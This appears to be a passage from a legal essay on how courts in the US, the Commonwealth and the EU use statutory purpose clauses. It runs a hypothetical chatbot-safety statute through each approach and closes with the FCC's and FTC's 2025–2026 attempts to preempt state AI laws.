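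Kagan still considered the Act's purposes. She wrote that the Service could protect rivers by regulating the public land beside them, making agreements with Alaska, asking other agencies to act or buying the riverbeds, so her reading would probably have satisfied the enacted purposes canon too. She also used the purpose section to support her reading. That section covers both conservation and Alaskans' "economic and social needs", and she described the Act as a settlement between the two aims. The Service argued that "solely" limited the exemption to regulations written only for public lands. Kagan accepted that this was grammatically possible but rejected it, partly because the Service could then have avoided the exemption, and upset the settlement, by writing its regulations to cover everyone's land.

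Justice Sotomayor joined the opinion but wrote separately, with Justice Ginsburg, that section 103(c) "cannot nullify Congress' purposes". She observed that if the Service had no power over the river, a visitor barred from dumping rubbish on the bank could wade in and dump it in the water. She thought the Service probably kept the power to regulate rivers where necessary to protect neighbouring parkland, a question the majority left open. *Sturgeon* firmly supports the rule that a purpose clause cannot override clear words, but the Court never had to choose between clear words and the complete defeat of a stated purpose.

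### Broad aims and narrow aims

Textualists also distrust purpose because a judge can often describe it in whatever way produces the preferred result. In *Fischer*, the case about the Capitol breach, one part of the obstruction law punished people who destroy or conceal documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. The next part punished anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" a proceeding. The Enron scandal had exposed a gap in earlier law, which made it a crime to persuade others to shred documents but not to shred them oneself. If Congress's purpose was to close that gap, the second part covers only other ways of tampering with evidence, but if its purpose was to protect official proceedings, the second part also covers people who disrupt one by entering the building. The majority chose the narrower purpose. As Kovner notes, one cannot tell from the text whether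 lawmakers facing a huge fraud wanted tough new penalties for obstruction or a limited repair.

Scalia's solution was to describe a purpose "as concretely as possible, not abstractly", and never in a way that "smuggles in the answer". This gives judges less discretion, but it tends to favor whoever wants the law to cover less, because a concrete description usually stays close to the cases lawmakers already knew about. In a dispute over a technology that appeared later, that will often be the company selling it.

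When a statute has several purposes, judges can also choose which to emphasise. *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) concerned a provision that lets some drug offenders receive less than the mandatory minimum sentence. Congress had extended it to a defendant who "does not have" more than four criminal history points, a prior three-point offence, "and" a prior two-point violent offence. The Court had to decide whether any one of these disqualified a defendant or whether it took all three. Justice Kagan, for the majority, held that one was enough, partly because that reading better separated serious offenders from less serious ones. Justice Gorsuch would have required all three, and began his dissent by recalling that Congress had passed the law to reduce prison populations. Each accused the other of relying on purpose. Kovner thinks both did, since Kagan emphasised sorting offenders by seriousness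 and Gorsuch emphasised leniency.

A purpose that everyone agrees on may still not show which mistakes the legislature most wanted to avoid. Federal law allows the government to deport non-citizens convicted under a state law "relating to" a federally controlled drug. Kansas controlled 306 drugs, nine of which were not on the federal list. If every Kansas drug conviction counted, the government could deport some people over drugs that federal law did not control, but if none did, some people convicted over federally controlled drugs could stay. In *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against deportation. Kovner, who argued the case for the government, says the text does not show which of these outcomes Congress thought worse. A clause stating that the law's purpose was to deport drug offenders would not have shown this either.

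### Choosing among texts

Critics reply that judges can choose texts as freely as purposes. Eskridge and Nourse (2021) argue that judges select texts and contexts to reach particular results, without any legal basis for the selection. Nourse (2019) observed that the Supreme Court justices' shared attention to text did not lead them to the same results in their 2018 decisions. *Pulsifer* supports the critics. The justices disagreed about the effect of "and" in a three-item list, and Gorsuch, a committed textualist, dissented along with two liberal justices. In *King v. Burwell*, the ruling depended on whether a judge concentrated on "established by the State" or gave more weight to the provisions on "qualified individuals".

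These cases undermine the claim that textualism keeps judges' preferences out of their decisions. They weaken Manning's argument less, because a legislator who wants to limit a law can only do it with words, even if judges sometimes read them badly. Text also usually gives judges fewer readings to choose from than purpose does. The list in *Pulsifer* had two serious readings, while a judge could describe the aims of the whole law in many ways. But the prefatory-materials canon is vulnerable because it lets a purpose clause count only if the operative words are unclear, and judges often disagree about whether they are, as the majority and the dissent did in *King*.

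### Experiments on words and purposes

Textualists claim to read a statute as a reasonable reader would, so it matters how people actually read rules. Researchers have studied this by giving participants short stories in which a rule's words and purpose conflict, then asking whether the person in the story broke the rule. One example is the commuter who dozes in Schauer's railway station despite the ban on sleeping there. In the reverse case, a man spreads out bedding in the station for the night but lies awake, so he obeys the words of the ban but defeats its purpose.

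*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that both a rule's words and its purpose influenced people's judgments about whether the rule had been broken, with the words having the greater effect. Participants gave more weight to purpose when conditions favoured a spontaneous answer and followed the words more closely when conditions favoured analysis.

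*Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger project that extended the research to fifteen countries, with 5,794 participants across its studies. People mostly followed a rule's letter over its spirit, but the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries because participants' moral views of the act affected their answers more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more literal than lay people and more inclined to set their moral views aside. Participants also followed the words more closely when they played a game in pairs that rewarded them for giving matching answers without communicating. The researchers suggest that literal meaning gives people with different moral views an obvious point to agree on.

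*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar pattern in six experiments with 2,473 participants, 293 of them law students. Moral judgments, including judgments about whether the rule's purpose was good, led people away from literal readings. This effect was stronger under time pressure and weaker when people had time to reflect. The research team overlapped heavily with that of the fifteen-country project, so this is not independent confirmation.

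The experiments support the textualist claim about ordinary readers as a general tendency, with a good deal of variation. They cannot by themselves show how judges ought to read statutes. Legal experts may read literally because they were trained to, which does not make the training right. The matching game is more useful to textualists because it suggests that literal readings help people predict one another's decisions, and predictability is a good reason for judges to follow the words. But a purpose clause is also public wording, and it might help people coordinate too. The experiments set a rule's words against the purpose behind it. They were not designed to test a purpose enacted alongside the rule, so they provide little evidence for or against Stack's canon.

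### The chatbot under the textualist view

In the dispute over the model statute, a textualist judge would begin with section 2, which lets the Authority set "safety standards". If "safety" plainly includes protection from psychological harm, the Authority wins, and the reference to "physical injury" in the purpose clause (section 1) cannot narrow its power. If "safety" plainly means only bodily safety, the company wins without relying on section 1. The purpose clause matters only if both meanings are permissible, and then it favours the company. The company therefore needs only to persuade the judge that "safety" is unclear, while the Authority has to argue that the word plainly covers psychological harm. If the word "product" is also unclear, section 1 can break that tie in the Authority's favour.

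## The view that purpose comes first in Commonwealth and European courts

American judges can disagree about purpose clauses partly because Congress has never given them a general instruction on how to use a statute's purpose. Several parliaments in the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, have given their judges one in an interpretation act, a statute about how to read other statutes. British judges and the Court of Justice of the European Union developed similar approaches in their case law.

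### Three interpretation statutes

Australia has the firmest instruction. Section 15AA of the federal *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* requires judges to prefer "the interpretation that would best achieve the purpose or object of the Act". Until 2011, it only required them to prefer a reading that promoted the purpose over one that did not, and Victoria still has a similar rule. As Smith points out, this weaker rule does not help when two readings both promote the purpose, but to different extents. Suppose a law meant to reduce factory injuries requires guards that protect "persons at work". The phrase might cover only the factory's employees, or visiting repairers too. Both readings reduce injuries, so the weaker rule gives judges no basis for choosing between them, while the current section 15AA seems to favour protecting the repairers.

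Section 15AA applies even if an Act does not state its purpose, in which case the judge has to infer one from the provisions. Section 15AB also lets judges consult material outside the Act, such as law reform reports and the minister's speech introducing the bill, to confirm the ordinary meaning of the words or to resolve an ambiguity or absurdity. Section 13 makes preambles part of the Act, so an Australian judge could not dismiss one for the reason Chief Justice Fuller gave in *Yazoo*.

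New Zealand's rule is less directive. Section 10 of the *Legislation Act 2019* requires judges to find the meaning of legislation "from its text and in the light of its purpose and its context". They must always consider purpose, even when the legislation does not state it, but they do not have to choose the reading that serves it best. The section counts preambles, headings, examples and diagrams as part of the text, so judges can use these to help identify an unstated purpose.

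Section 12 of Canada's *Interpretation Act* (1985) deems every enactment "remedial" and calls for the "fair, large and liberal" interpretation that "best ensures the attainment of its objects". Judges traditionally read remedial laws, which corrected some defect in the existing law, more generously than laws that imposed taxes or punishments. Section 12 extends the generous approach to all enactments. It does not mention unstated purposes, but many enactments have no purpose clause, so judges have to infer their objects.

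None of these provisions lets a judge choose a purpose first and then fit the words to it. Proctor's *Text is surest guide to intention* (2023), an article in a Queensland legal magazine, collects statements by Australia's High Court that interpretation must begin with the text. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Interpretation and application of legislation*, official guidance for people who design New Zealand's laws, also starts from the words' natural or ordinary meaning.

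The main difference from the prefatory-materials canon is that an Australian judge considers purpose while deciding what the operative words mean, not only after finding them unclear. The judge may therefore find an ambiguity that a first reading would have missed. Section 15AA is also more demanding than Stack's canon, because judges must choose, from the readings that would not defeat the purpose, the one that best achieves it.

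### Cloned embryos and 5G antennas

Legislators cannot describe technologies that do not exist, and they may take years to amend a law after one appears. A duty to serve a law's purpose lets judges apply old provisions to new technologies in the meantime. New Zealand and Canada support this with a separate rule that legislation applies to circumstances "as they arise".

British judges faced such a gap when scientists learned to clone human cells. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up an authority to license work on human embryos outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In cell nuclear replacement, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from another cell, so fertilisation never happens. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, argued that the authority therefore had no power to license the technique.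 If so, the Act did not restrict the creation of cloned embryos at all.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the Alliance in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). Lord Bingham wrote that a court should give effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". He thought the Act was meant to protect live human embryos outside the body however they came about, and that it mentioned fertilisation only because Parliament knew of no other way to create one. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat Acts as "always speaking", which means applying them to present-day conditions.

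Bingham illustrated the limits with an imaginary Act about dogs. A court could not apply it to cats, but could apply it to an animal that people now regard as a dog, even if they did not when Parliament passed the Act. The judges kept to this limit when they considered the 1990 Act's ban on replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. They held that the ban did not cover cell nuclear replacement, because that process starts with an egg.

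Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objects that Bingham had his history wrong. The Warnock Report of 1984, which led to the Act, and the government's White Paper had both discussed cell nuclear replacement. If Parliament knew about the technique, its reference to fertilisation may have been deliberate. That makes *Quintavalle* a poor example of a technology nobody foresaw. The objection does not undermine Bingham's other reason, that a Parliament that wanted strict control over embryo research would hardly have left cloned embryos without any. Parliament also proved able to act quickly, banning the placing of a cloned embryo in a woman's womb less than three weeks after a lower court accepted the Alliance's argument in November 2001. But that law did not regulate research, which still depended on how judges read the 1990 Act.

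Canada's Supreme Court was less willing to extend an old law in *Telus Communications Inc. v. Federation of Canadian Municipalities* (2025). Under the Telecommunications Act of 1993, phone companies may build "transmission lines" on public property with the consent of the local authority. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the telecoms regulator can set them. Older mobile networks in Canada used about 13,000 large towers. A full 5G network would need an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 small antennas, many of them on city property such as lamp posts and bus shelters. The companies wanted a ruling that the regulator could settle disputes over these antennas too.

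The companies lost by seven votes to two. Justice Moreau, for the majority, agreed that an old law can cover new technology. A fibre-optic cable can be a "transmission line", like a copper wire. But an antenna sends radio waves in many directions, and the provisions on burying a line or changing its route make no sense for it. Parliament had also used another term, "transmission facility", that included antennas. The companies relied on the Act's stated objective of orderly telecommunications development, but Moreau held that general objectives cannot by themselves give the regulator power over a matter. This objective also did not require the reading that suited the companies best, because Parliament also had reason to let cities negotiate over where antennas go.

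Justice Côté, in dissent, agreed that the objectives could not create a power, but thought they should guide the reading of "transmission line". She reasoned that a 5G antenna does the same job as a cable and connects to one, so a law meant to be neutral between technologies should treat them alike. She also argued that Parliament had left the term undefined so that its meaning could expand. The judges used the same method and considered the same objectives, but disagreed about whether the law covered the new technology.

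The two cases suggest a limit to how far a purposive court will stretch old words. A cloned embryo is still an embryo in ordinary speech, so the judges only had to get around the phrase about fertilisation, but few people would call an antenna a line. Regulators relying on an old law are therefore safer if its main noun already describes the new technology. If it doesn't, a broad statement of aims probably won't be enough.

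### How far a law pursues its purpose

Chief Justice Gleeson gave the best-known warning against overusing purpose in the High Court of Australia's *Carr v The State of Western Australia* (2007). Police filmed Michael Carr, with his knowledge, as they questioned him in an interview room about a bank robbery, and he made no substantial admissions. He then talked to officers in the station's lockup, where a camera recorded him without his knowledge, and his admissions there formed most of the evidence against him. He received a six-year sentence.

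Western Australia had passed a law to deal with disputes over what suspects had told the police. In serious cases, a court could not admit evidence of an admission unless there was a videotape of it, a reasonable excuse for not having one, or exceptional circumstances. One reasonable excuse was that the suspect "did not consent" to recording. Carr argued that the law was therefore based on police needing consent, and that the court should exclude a tape made without it. Excluding the tape would arguably have served the law's purpose of protecting people against unfair police conduct.

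Gleeson agreed that the law seemed to rest on an assumption that consent was needed, but he would not turn that assumption into a rule that Parliament had not written. Everyone knew the law's general purpose. The dispute was over how far the law went to achieve it, which restating the purpose could not settle. "Legislation rarely pursues a single purpose at all costs," he wrote, and a court that assumed otherwise might end up legislating. He gave the example of income tax, which exists to raise revenue, though nobody thinks judges should therefore decide every tax dispute in the government's favour.

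Justice Kirby dissented. He thought the law was meant both to secure a reliable record of admissions and to ensure that police obtained them by acceptable means, and that the majority's reading served only the first purpose. His dissent exposes a weakness in Gleeson's approach. A judge who treats a law as a compromise still has to decide what the parties to it wanted, and judges can disagree about that too.

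*Carr* was decided before the 2011 amendment, when judges only had to prefer a reading that promoted the purpose. It is hard to read the new wording, "best achieve", as requiring judges to go as far as the words allow, because the literal duty in the tax example, to raise as much revenue as possible, would be just as absurd after the amendment. *The Never Ending Challenge*, an article on drafting and interpreting statutes, concludes that the amended section does not "swamp" the other rules of interpretation. Smith observes that courts sometimes read such duties narrowly. Queensland's version explicitly limits the duty so that it does not create or extend criminal liability.

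Gleeson's warning is close to the American textualists' argument in *Rodriguez*, although a statute required him to favour purpose. The two approaches differ less than their names suggest. Commonwealth judges use purpose more freely to decide what a word can mean, but they too refuse to extend a law further than the legislature chose to go. An objects clause helps them find that limit only if it is specific enough. Smith calls many of these clauses "notoriously unhelpful", and Australian judges disagreed over whether an AI system can be an inventor even though the Patents Act has an objects clause.

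### Wording, context and objectives in EU law

The Court of Justice, which has the final word on the meaning of EU law, interprets a provision by considering its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. It had adopted this formula by the early 1980s and repeats it in many judgments, including those on automated decisions.

The Court relies so much on objectives partly because EU laws exist in twenty-four equally authoritative languages, and the versions do not always match. When they differ, a judge cannot decide a case on wording alone. *Stauder v Ulm* (1969) concerned a scheme to sell cheap butter to people on welfare. Two of the four language versions, including the German, required a coupon showing the buyer's name. The others required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. Erich Stauder, a German war victim, objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers.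 The Court chose the less intrusive requirement because it was enough to achieve the scheme's aims.

Judges also rarely have to guess what the EU's lawmakers wanted to achieve. The EU's treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, so every regulation and directive has recitals, whereas most American federal laws state no purpose. Some EU laws, including the AI Act in Article 1, also state their purposes in the articles, which carry more weight than recitals.

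The usual authority on the legal effect of recitals is *Nilsson* (1998), in which the European Court of Justice held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court added that a recital cannot justify a reading clearly contrary to a provision's wording. A recital can still help explain an article. For example, if an article regulates "remote" identification and a recital describes identification from a distance without the person's involvement, a court can use the recital to decide what "remote" covers. But if the article applies only to public places, a court cannot use a recital about private offices to extend it to them.

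The line between explaining and adding is less firm in practice. A 2004 regulation entitles air passengers to compensation of €250 to €600 for cancelled flights. Its article on delays provides for help such as meals and hotel rooms, but does not mention compensation. In *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009), the Court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim compensation too. It relied on the regulation's aim of protecting passengers, a recital that mentions long delays, and the principle of treating similar cases alike. Airlines argued that this contradicted the regulation, but the Court confirmed its ruling in 2012. The Court could say it had followed *Nilsson*, because no article expressly denied compensation for delay. An American textualist would probably have treated the omission as deliberate, and after *Carr* an Australian judge might have too.

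### Improper purpose

Purpose can also limit a public body whose power plainly covers what it has done. A court may set aside a decision if the body used its power for an aim that the statute does not serve. Lawyers call this ground improper purpose, and in English law they usually trace it to the House of Lords' decision in *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968).

Farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which set a price for each of eleven regions. The south-eastern farmers received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west, but thought their lower transport costs justified a difference of about three and a half pence. Other regions would have lost money from a larger difference, so the south-east could not win a majority on the Board. The Agricultural Marketing Act 1958 provided for a committee to investigate complaints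 about the scheme "if the Minister in any case so directs". The farmers asked the minister to refer their complaint to the committee, and he refused. An official wrote to them that the minister had "unfettered discretion" in the matter.

The Act contained no express limit on that discretion, but Lord Reid held that Parliament must have meant the minister to use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act". The courts had to decide what those objects were, because that was a question of law. Reid worked them out from the Act as a whole, without a purpose clause. Parliament had forced farmers into a scheme run by a majority of producers, and had provided the committee to protect those the majority might treat unfairly. The minister had reasoned that the complaint raised wide issues and that the industry should govern itself. Reid replied that the committee was there to deal with wide issues.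 Another letter from the ministry had indicated that the minister would be expected to act if the committee upheld the complaint, but that was not a good reason to prevent the committee from investigating.

The rule leaves public bodies considerable discretion. Reid rejected the farmers' claim that the minister had to refer every genuine complaint, and accepted that he could refuse complaints that were frivolous or better suited to arbitration. Eight days after the judgment, the minister told Parliament that he was sending the farmers' complaint to the committee (Hansard, 22 February 1968). The committee found largely for the farmers, but he declined to change the prices. *Padfield* required him to consider the complaint in line with the Act's purpose, but did not require him to decide in the farmers' favour.

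The rule applies whether the public body is regulating other people or acting on its own account. Dobson, in *Threads of Steel*, describes *Padfield* as affecting the decisions of "all local and public authorities". Suppose a regulator licenses self-driving cars under a road safety law and delays a safe car's licence to protect local taxi drivers. It has used a safety power for an economic aim. Now suppose a statute lets a city install cameras in public housing to protect tenants from crime, and the city adds facial recognition software to record who attends meetings against a rent increase. The city is deploying technology rather than regulating it, but the same objection applies, because monitoring critics of the rent is not part of the purpose for which it was given the power. A private landlord who did this might break other laws, such as privacy laws, but *Padfield* would not apply,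 because no statute gave the landlord a public power.

Such a claim is harder to win when a public body has mixed motives. In the 1980s the Inner London Education Authority, which had a power to publish information, paid an advertising agency to inform Londoners about planned spending cuts and persuade them to oppose the cuts. A judge held the decision unlawful because the wish to persuade had materially influenced it. The EU equivalent, misuse of powers, is harder to prove because it requires objective evidence that an institution's only or main aim was improper. In either system a claimant needs to find out what the body was trying to do. Software might make this easier, since its settings can record what officials set it to look for.

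### The chatbot in an Australian court

If the Automated Products Act were Australian, a judge would consider its aim of reducing physical injury (section 1) when deciding what "safety" and "products" mean in section 2, even if both words seemed clear. Treating software as a "product" would serve that aim better than excluding it, which helps the Authority. The company has the better argument on "safety", because a power limited to bodily safety would already let the Authority shorten conversations if it could show that doing so prevents self-harm. A power over mental health in general would do little more to reduce physical injury, and *Carr* warns against assuming that Parliament wanted to pursue its aim as far as possible. Even if the judge gave "safety" its wider meaning, the company could cite *Padfield* and argue that the Authority must use the power to reduce physical injury, the same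 limit that Schauer's reasoning would impose. If section 1 were deleted, the judge would have to infer a purpose from the rest of the Act and might look at the minister's speech. The deletion would help the Authority if the minister had talked about protecting the public from every kind of harm.

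## How US courts let agencies reach new technologies and then drew limits

The Communications Act of 1934 opens with a purpose clause, Section 1, which creates the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make rapid and efficient wire and radio service available "so far as possible" to everyone in the country at reasonable charges. Section 2(a) applies the Act to all interstate communication by wire or radio. The operative provisions that follow mostly deal with particular industries. Title II covers common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve every customer on fair terms, and Title III covers broadcasters. Cable television and the internet came later, and the FCC has repeatedly had to persuade judges that the Act lets it regulate them.

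### Cable television and the start of ancillary authority

Early cable operators ran wires from tall antennas to homes with poor reception. By the 1960s they were also importing stations from distant cities. Midwest Television, which owned a station in San Diego, complained that Southwestern Cable was bringing in Los Angeles stations and splitting the local audience. While it investigated, the FCC ordered Southwestern not to expand into new areas. The Communications Act of 1934 did not mention cable, and a cable operator was neither a common carrier nor a broadcaster. The FCC had at first doubted its power over cable and had asked Congress for a law, but Congress did not pass one.

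The Supreme Court upheld the order in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968). Justice Harlan found nothing in the Act's language, history or purposes that confined the FCC to the activities described in its other provisions. Congress had wanted one agency to oversee a fast-changing field, and had told it to distribute broadcasting service fairly among communities. The FCC thought it could not do so if imported signals ruined local stations. Harlan limited the FCC's power over cable to what was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for television broadcasting. Lawyers use the term ancillary authority for power that the FCC claims over a matter the Act does not name because it needs that power to do a task the Act assigns.

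Four years later, in *United States v. Midwest Video Corp.* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld an FCC rule with a looser link to the agency's assigned task. The rule required cable operators with 3,500 or more subscribers to make their own programmes, which did not protect broadcasters. Four justices voted to uphold it because it would further the FCC's long-standing goals for television by giving communities more outlets and viewers more choice. Chief Justice Burger cast the fifth vote but thought the FCC's position strained "the outer limits" of its jurisdiction.

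The Court set a limit in *FCC v. Midwest Video Corp.* (1979). New rules required operators of that size to build at least twenty channels and to open some of them to the public, schools, local governments and anyone willing to lease time. The FCC cited the goals it had relied on successfully in 1972. Justice White, writing for the majority, held that those goals were not enough. The rules made cable operators carry other people's programmes without choosing among them, as a common carrier does, and the Act bars the FCC from treating broadcasters as common carriers. The FCC's power over cable came from its power over broadcasting, so the same bar applied. Without it, White wrote, the FCC's jurisdiction "would be unbounded". Justice Stevens, dissenting with two others, thought the provision was only a definition and left the FCC free to impose such duties.

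The FCC had the same goals in both cases, but its second set of rules conflicted with an operative provision that showed the limit Congress had set. Textualists say judges should look for this kind of evidence. Congress settled the policy question in 1984, when it added a title on cable to the Act and let local authorities require public channels.

### Policies without powers

In 2007 customers of Comcast, a cable company that also sold internet access, discovered that the company was interfering with their use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose what it was doing and show that it had stopped. But the FCC had classified cable internet access as an "information service", which is not subject to the duties of Title II, so it had to rely on ancillary authority. It cited section 1 and section 230(b), in the second of which Congress declared a policy of promoting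 "the continued development of the Internet".

The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the FCC's order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). By then, the FCC could use ancillary authority only if the matter was within the general reach of the Act, which Comcast conceded, and the action was reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that the statute gave the agency. Judge Tatel held that a statement of policy is not such a responsibility. In the cable cases, the FCC had used the Act's policies to explain how it was exercising its powers over broadcasting, but in *Comcast* it cited policies without tying them to an adequate power. Tatel pointed out that if policies were enough, the FCC could impose on internet providers almost any rule that applied to telephone companies, broadcasters or cable operators, and the second condition would mean nothing.

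The FCC's order would have failed under any of the three views of purpose clauses. Stack's canon lets a stated purpose rule out some readings of a power, and Australia's section 15AA lets it favour one reading over another, but neither lets a purpose clause grant a power by itself. Canada's Supreme Court later took the same position in *Telus*. An agency needs an operative provision that could plausibly cover the new technology before the parties can argue about how the purpose clause affects that provision's meaning.

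### Net neutrality without deference

After *Comcast*, the FCC looked for an operative provision to support net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic or to favour websites that pay them. In 2015 it reclassified internet access as a "telecommunications service", which made providers common carriers under Title II. It reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024. The appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 classification in 2016 and its reversal in 2019, because under *Chevron* it only had to decide whether the FCC's reading was reasonable.

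The 2024 rules came before a different federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, after the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*. In *In re MCP No. 185*, decided in January 2025, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself whether internet access is a telecommunications service or an information service. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it, while an information service offers a "capability" for doing things with information, such as retrieving or storing it. The FCC argued that customers buy transmission from their internet provider and that websites supply those capabilities. The court held that internet access is an information service because a provider at least gives customers the capability to retrieve information that others have stored.

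The opinion opened with a congressional finding that the internet has flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", but the court decided the case on the definitions. That was probably wise, because Congress's stated aims supported both sides. Section 1 calls for adequate service for everyone at reasonable charges, which might favour regulating providers. Section 230(b) declares a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", which favours leaving them alone. While *Chevron* stood, each FCC majority could choose the aim it preferred, and a court would usually accept the result. Courts must now find the best reading of the statute themselves, and they can't let that reading change with each election.

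The classification also affects the states. When the FCC gave up its Title II powers over internet providers in 2017, it tried to preempt state net neutrality laws, that is, to stop states from passing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the classification but struck down the blanket ban on state laws. It reasoned that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC had relied partly on the federal policy of light regulation, but the court followed *Comcast* and held that a policy statement could not give the agency that power.

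### The FCC's question about state AI laws

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on communications policy, calls the directive almost a "non-sequitur". The FCC had never claimed authority over AI, and the group found nothing relevant in the Communications Act. It concluded that the White House had picked the FCC because no other federal agency had both vaguely relevant jurisdiction and the power to preempt state law. In September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025), FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested using the Communications Act against AI rules like those of California and New York.

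Two weeks later the FCC issued two notices about obstacles to building communications networks. The one on wired networks, *Build America* (2025), was mainly about permits and fees. In the notice's only sentence about AI, quoted by the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, the FCC asked whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications services. In the notice on wireless networks, the FCC went a little further and asked for "legal theories" for preempting such laws, as HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025) reports.

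The wording of the question came from section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. Under section 253(a), no state or local law may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide a telecommunications service. Section 253(d) empowers and requires the FCC to preempt laws that violate this ban. Since 2018, the FCC has read the ban broadly, to cover any law that "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete on fair terms, and a federal appeals court largely upheld its approach in 2020. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the main business lobby, urged the FCC to use section 253 against state and local actions that delay broadband construction, and argued that the plain text supported this.

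Most state AI laws have little to do with telecommunications. A state rule requiring employers to test hiring software for racial bias, for example, doesn't stop anyone from selling telephone service. Section 253 would apply much more readily to a state ban on the software that routes calls through a network. Even then, section 253(b) protects state requirements that are neutral between competitors and necessary to protect public safety or "safeguard the rights of consumers", as many AI laws are meant to do. Since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, a law that affects only internet access may not affect a "telecommunications service" at all. The ruling helped companies that wanted less federal regulation, but it weakened the FCC's best argument for overriding state regulation.

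State attorneys general (2025) from twenty-two states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, told the FCC in reply comments filed in December 2025 that its question "reaches far beyond" the agency's authority. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other groups argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules, and noted that attempts in Congress to override those rules had met persistent opposition.

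The wired inquiry led to proposed rules in June 2026. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) lists four main proposals: a 120-day deadline for permits, a limit on fees, a rule that counts free goods and services towards that limit, and a ban on extra demands because a network also carries other services. None of them concerns AI laws. Comments closed on 5 November. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FCC dropped a plan to let its staff decide new kinds of preemption petitions, and suggests this may signal caution.

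The FCC's proposal introduces section 253 by quoting Congress's aims for the 1996 law, "to promote competition and reduce regulation" and to encourage new telecommunications technologies. The FCC cites these words, which would support an attack on state AI rules, as the law's preamble. They come before the enacting clause, so they are not an enacted purpose in Stack's sense. Under *Yazoo*, a court would consult them only if the meaning of section 253 were in doubt.

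### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, while the FCC was still taking comments. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the order does not itself preempt any state law. It directs four agencies to act, each of which needs its own legal authority to do so. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) reports that the order directed the FCC to open a proceeding on whether federal AI standards can preempt state laws. Carr, the FCC chairman, told senators he would be "open-minded" about it.

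The order declares a national policy of keeping AI regulation light. That declaration gives the FCC less support than the policies it cited in *Comcast*, because Congress had enacted those policies, and a president can tell an agency which of its powers to use but cannot give it new ones.

The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a review identifying onerous state laws, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that it had not done so. The FCC's step was not due until ninety days after Commerce identified the laws. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the order, a White House framework for legislation and one proposed agency statement, but no FCC ruling. Congress was still debating bills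 on the subject, and Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that there was no comprehensive federal AI law.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The proposed agency statement came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which applies that ban to companies that steer their models' answers.

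The FTC (2026) argues that people who ask a model a question reasonably expect the most accurate answer it can give. A company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC's example is Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law, since revised, against discrimination by automated systems. The FTC concludes that federal law implicitly displaces such a statute wherever the two conflict.

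According to the FTC's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by telling customers clearly what its model prioritises. If so, it can obey both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by adjusting the model and disclosing the adjustment. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act, and it would be hard to show that a ban on deceiving consumers has the purpose of protecting AI companies from state discrimination law.

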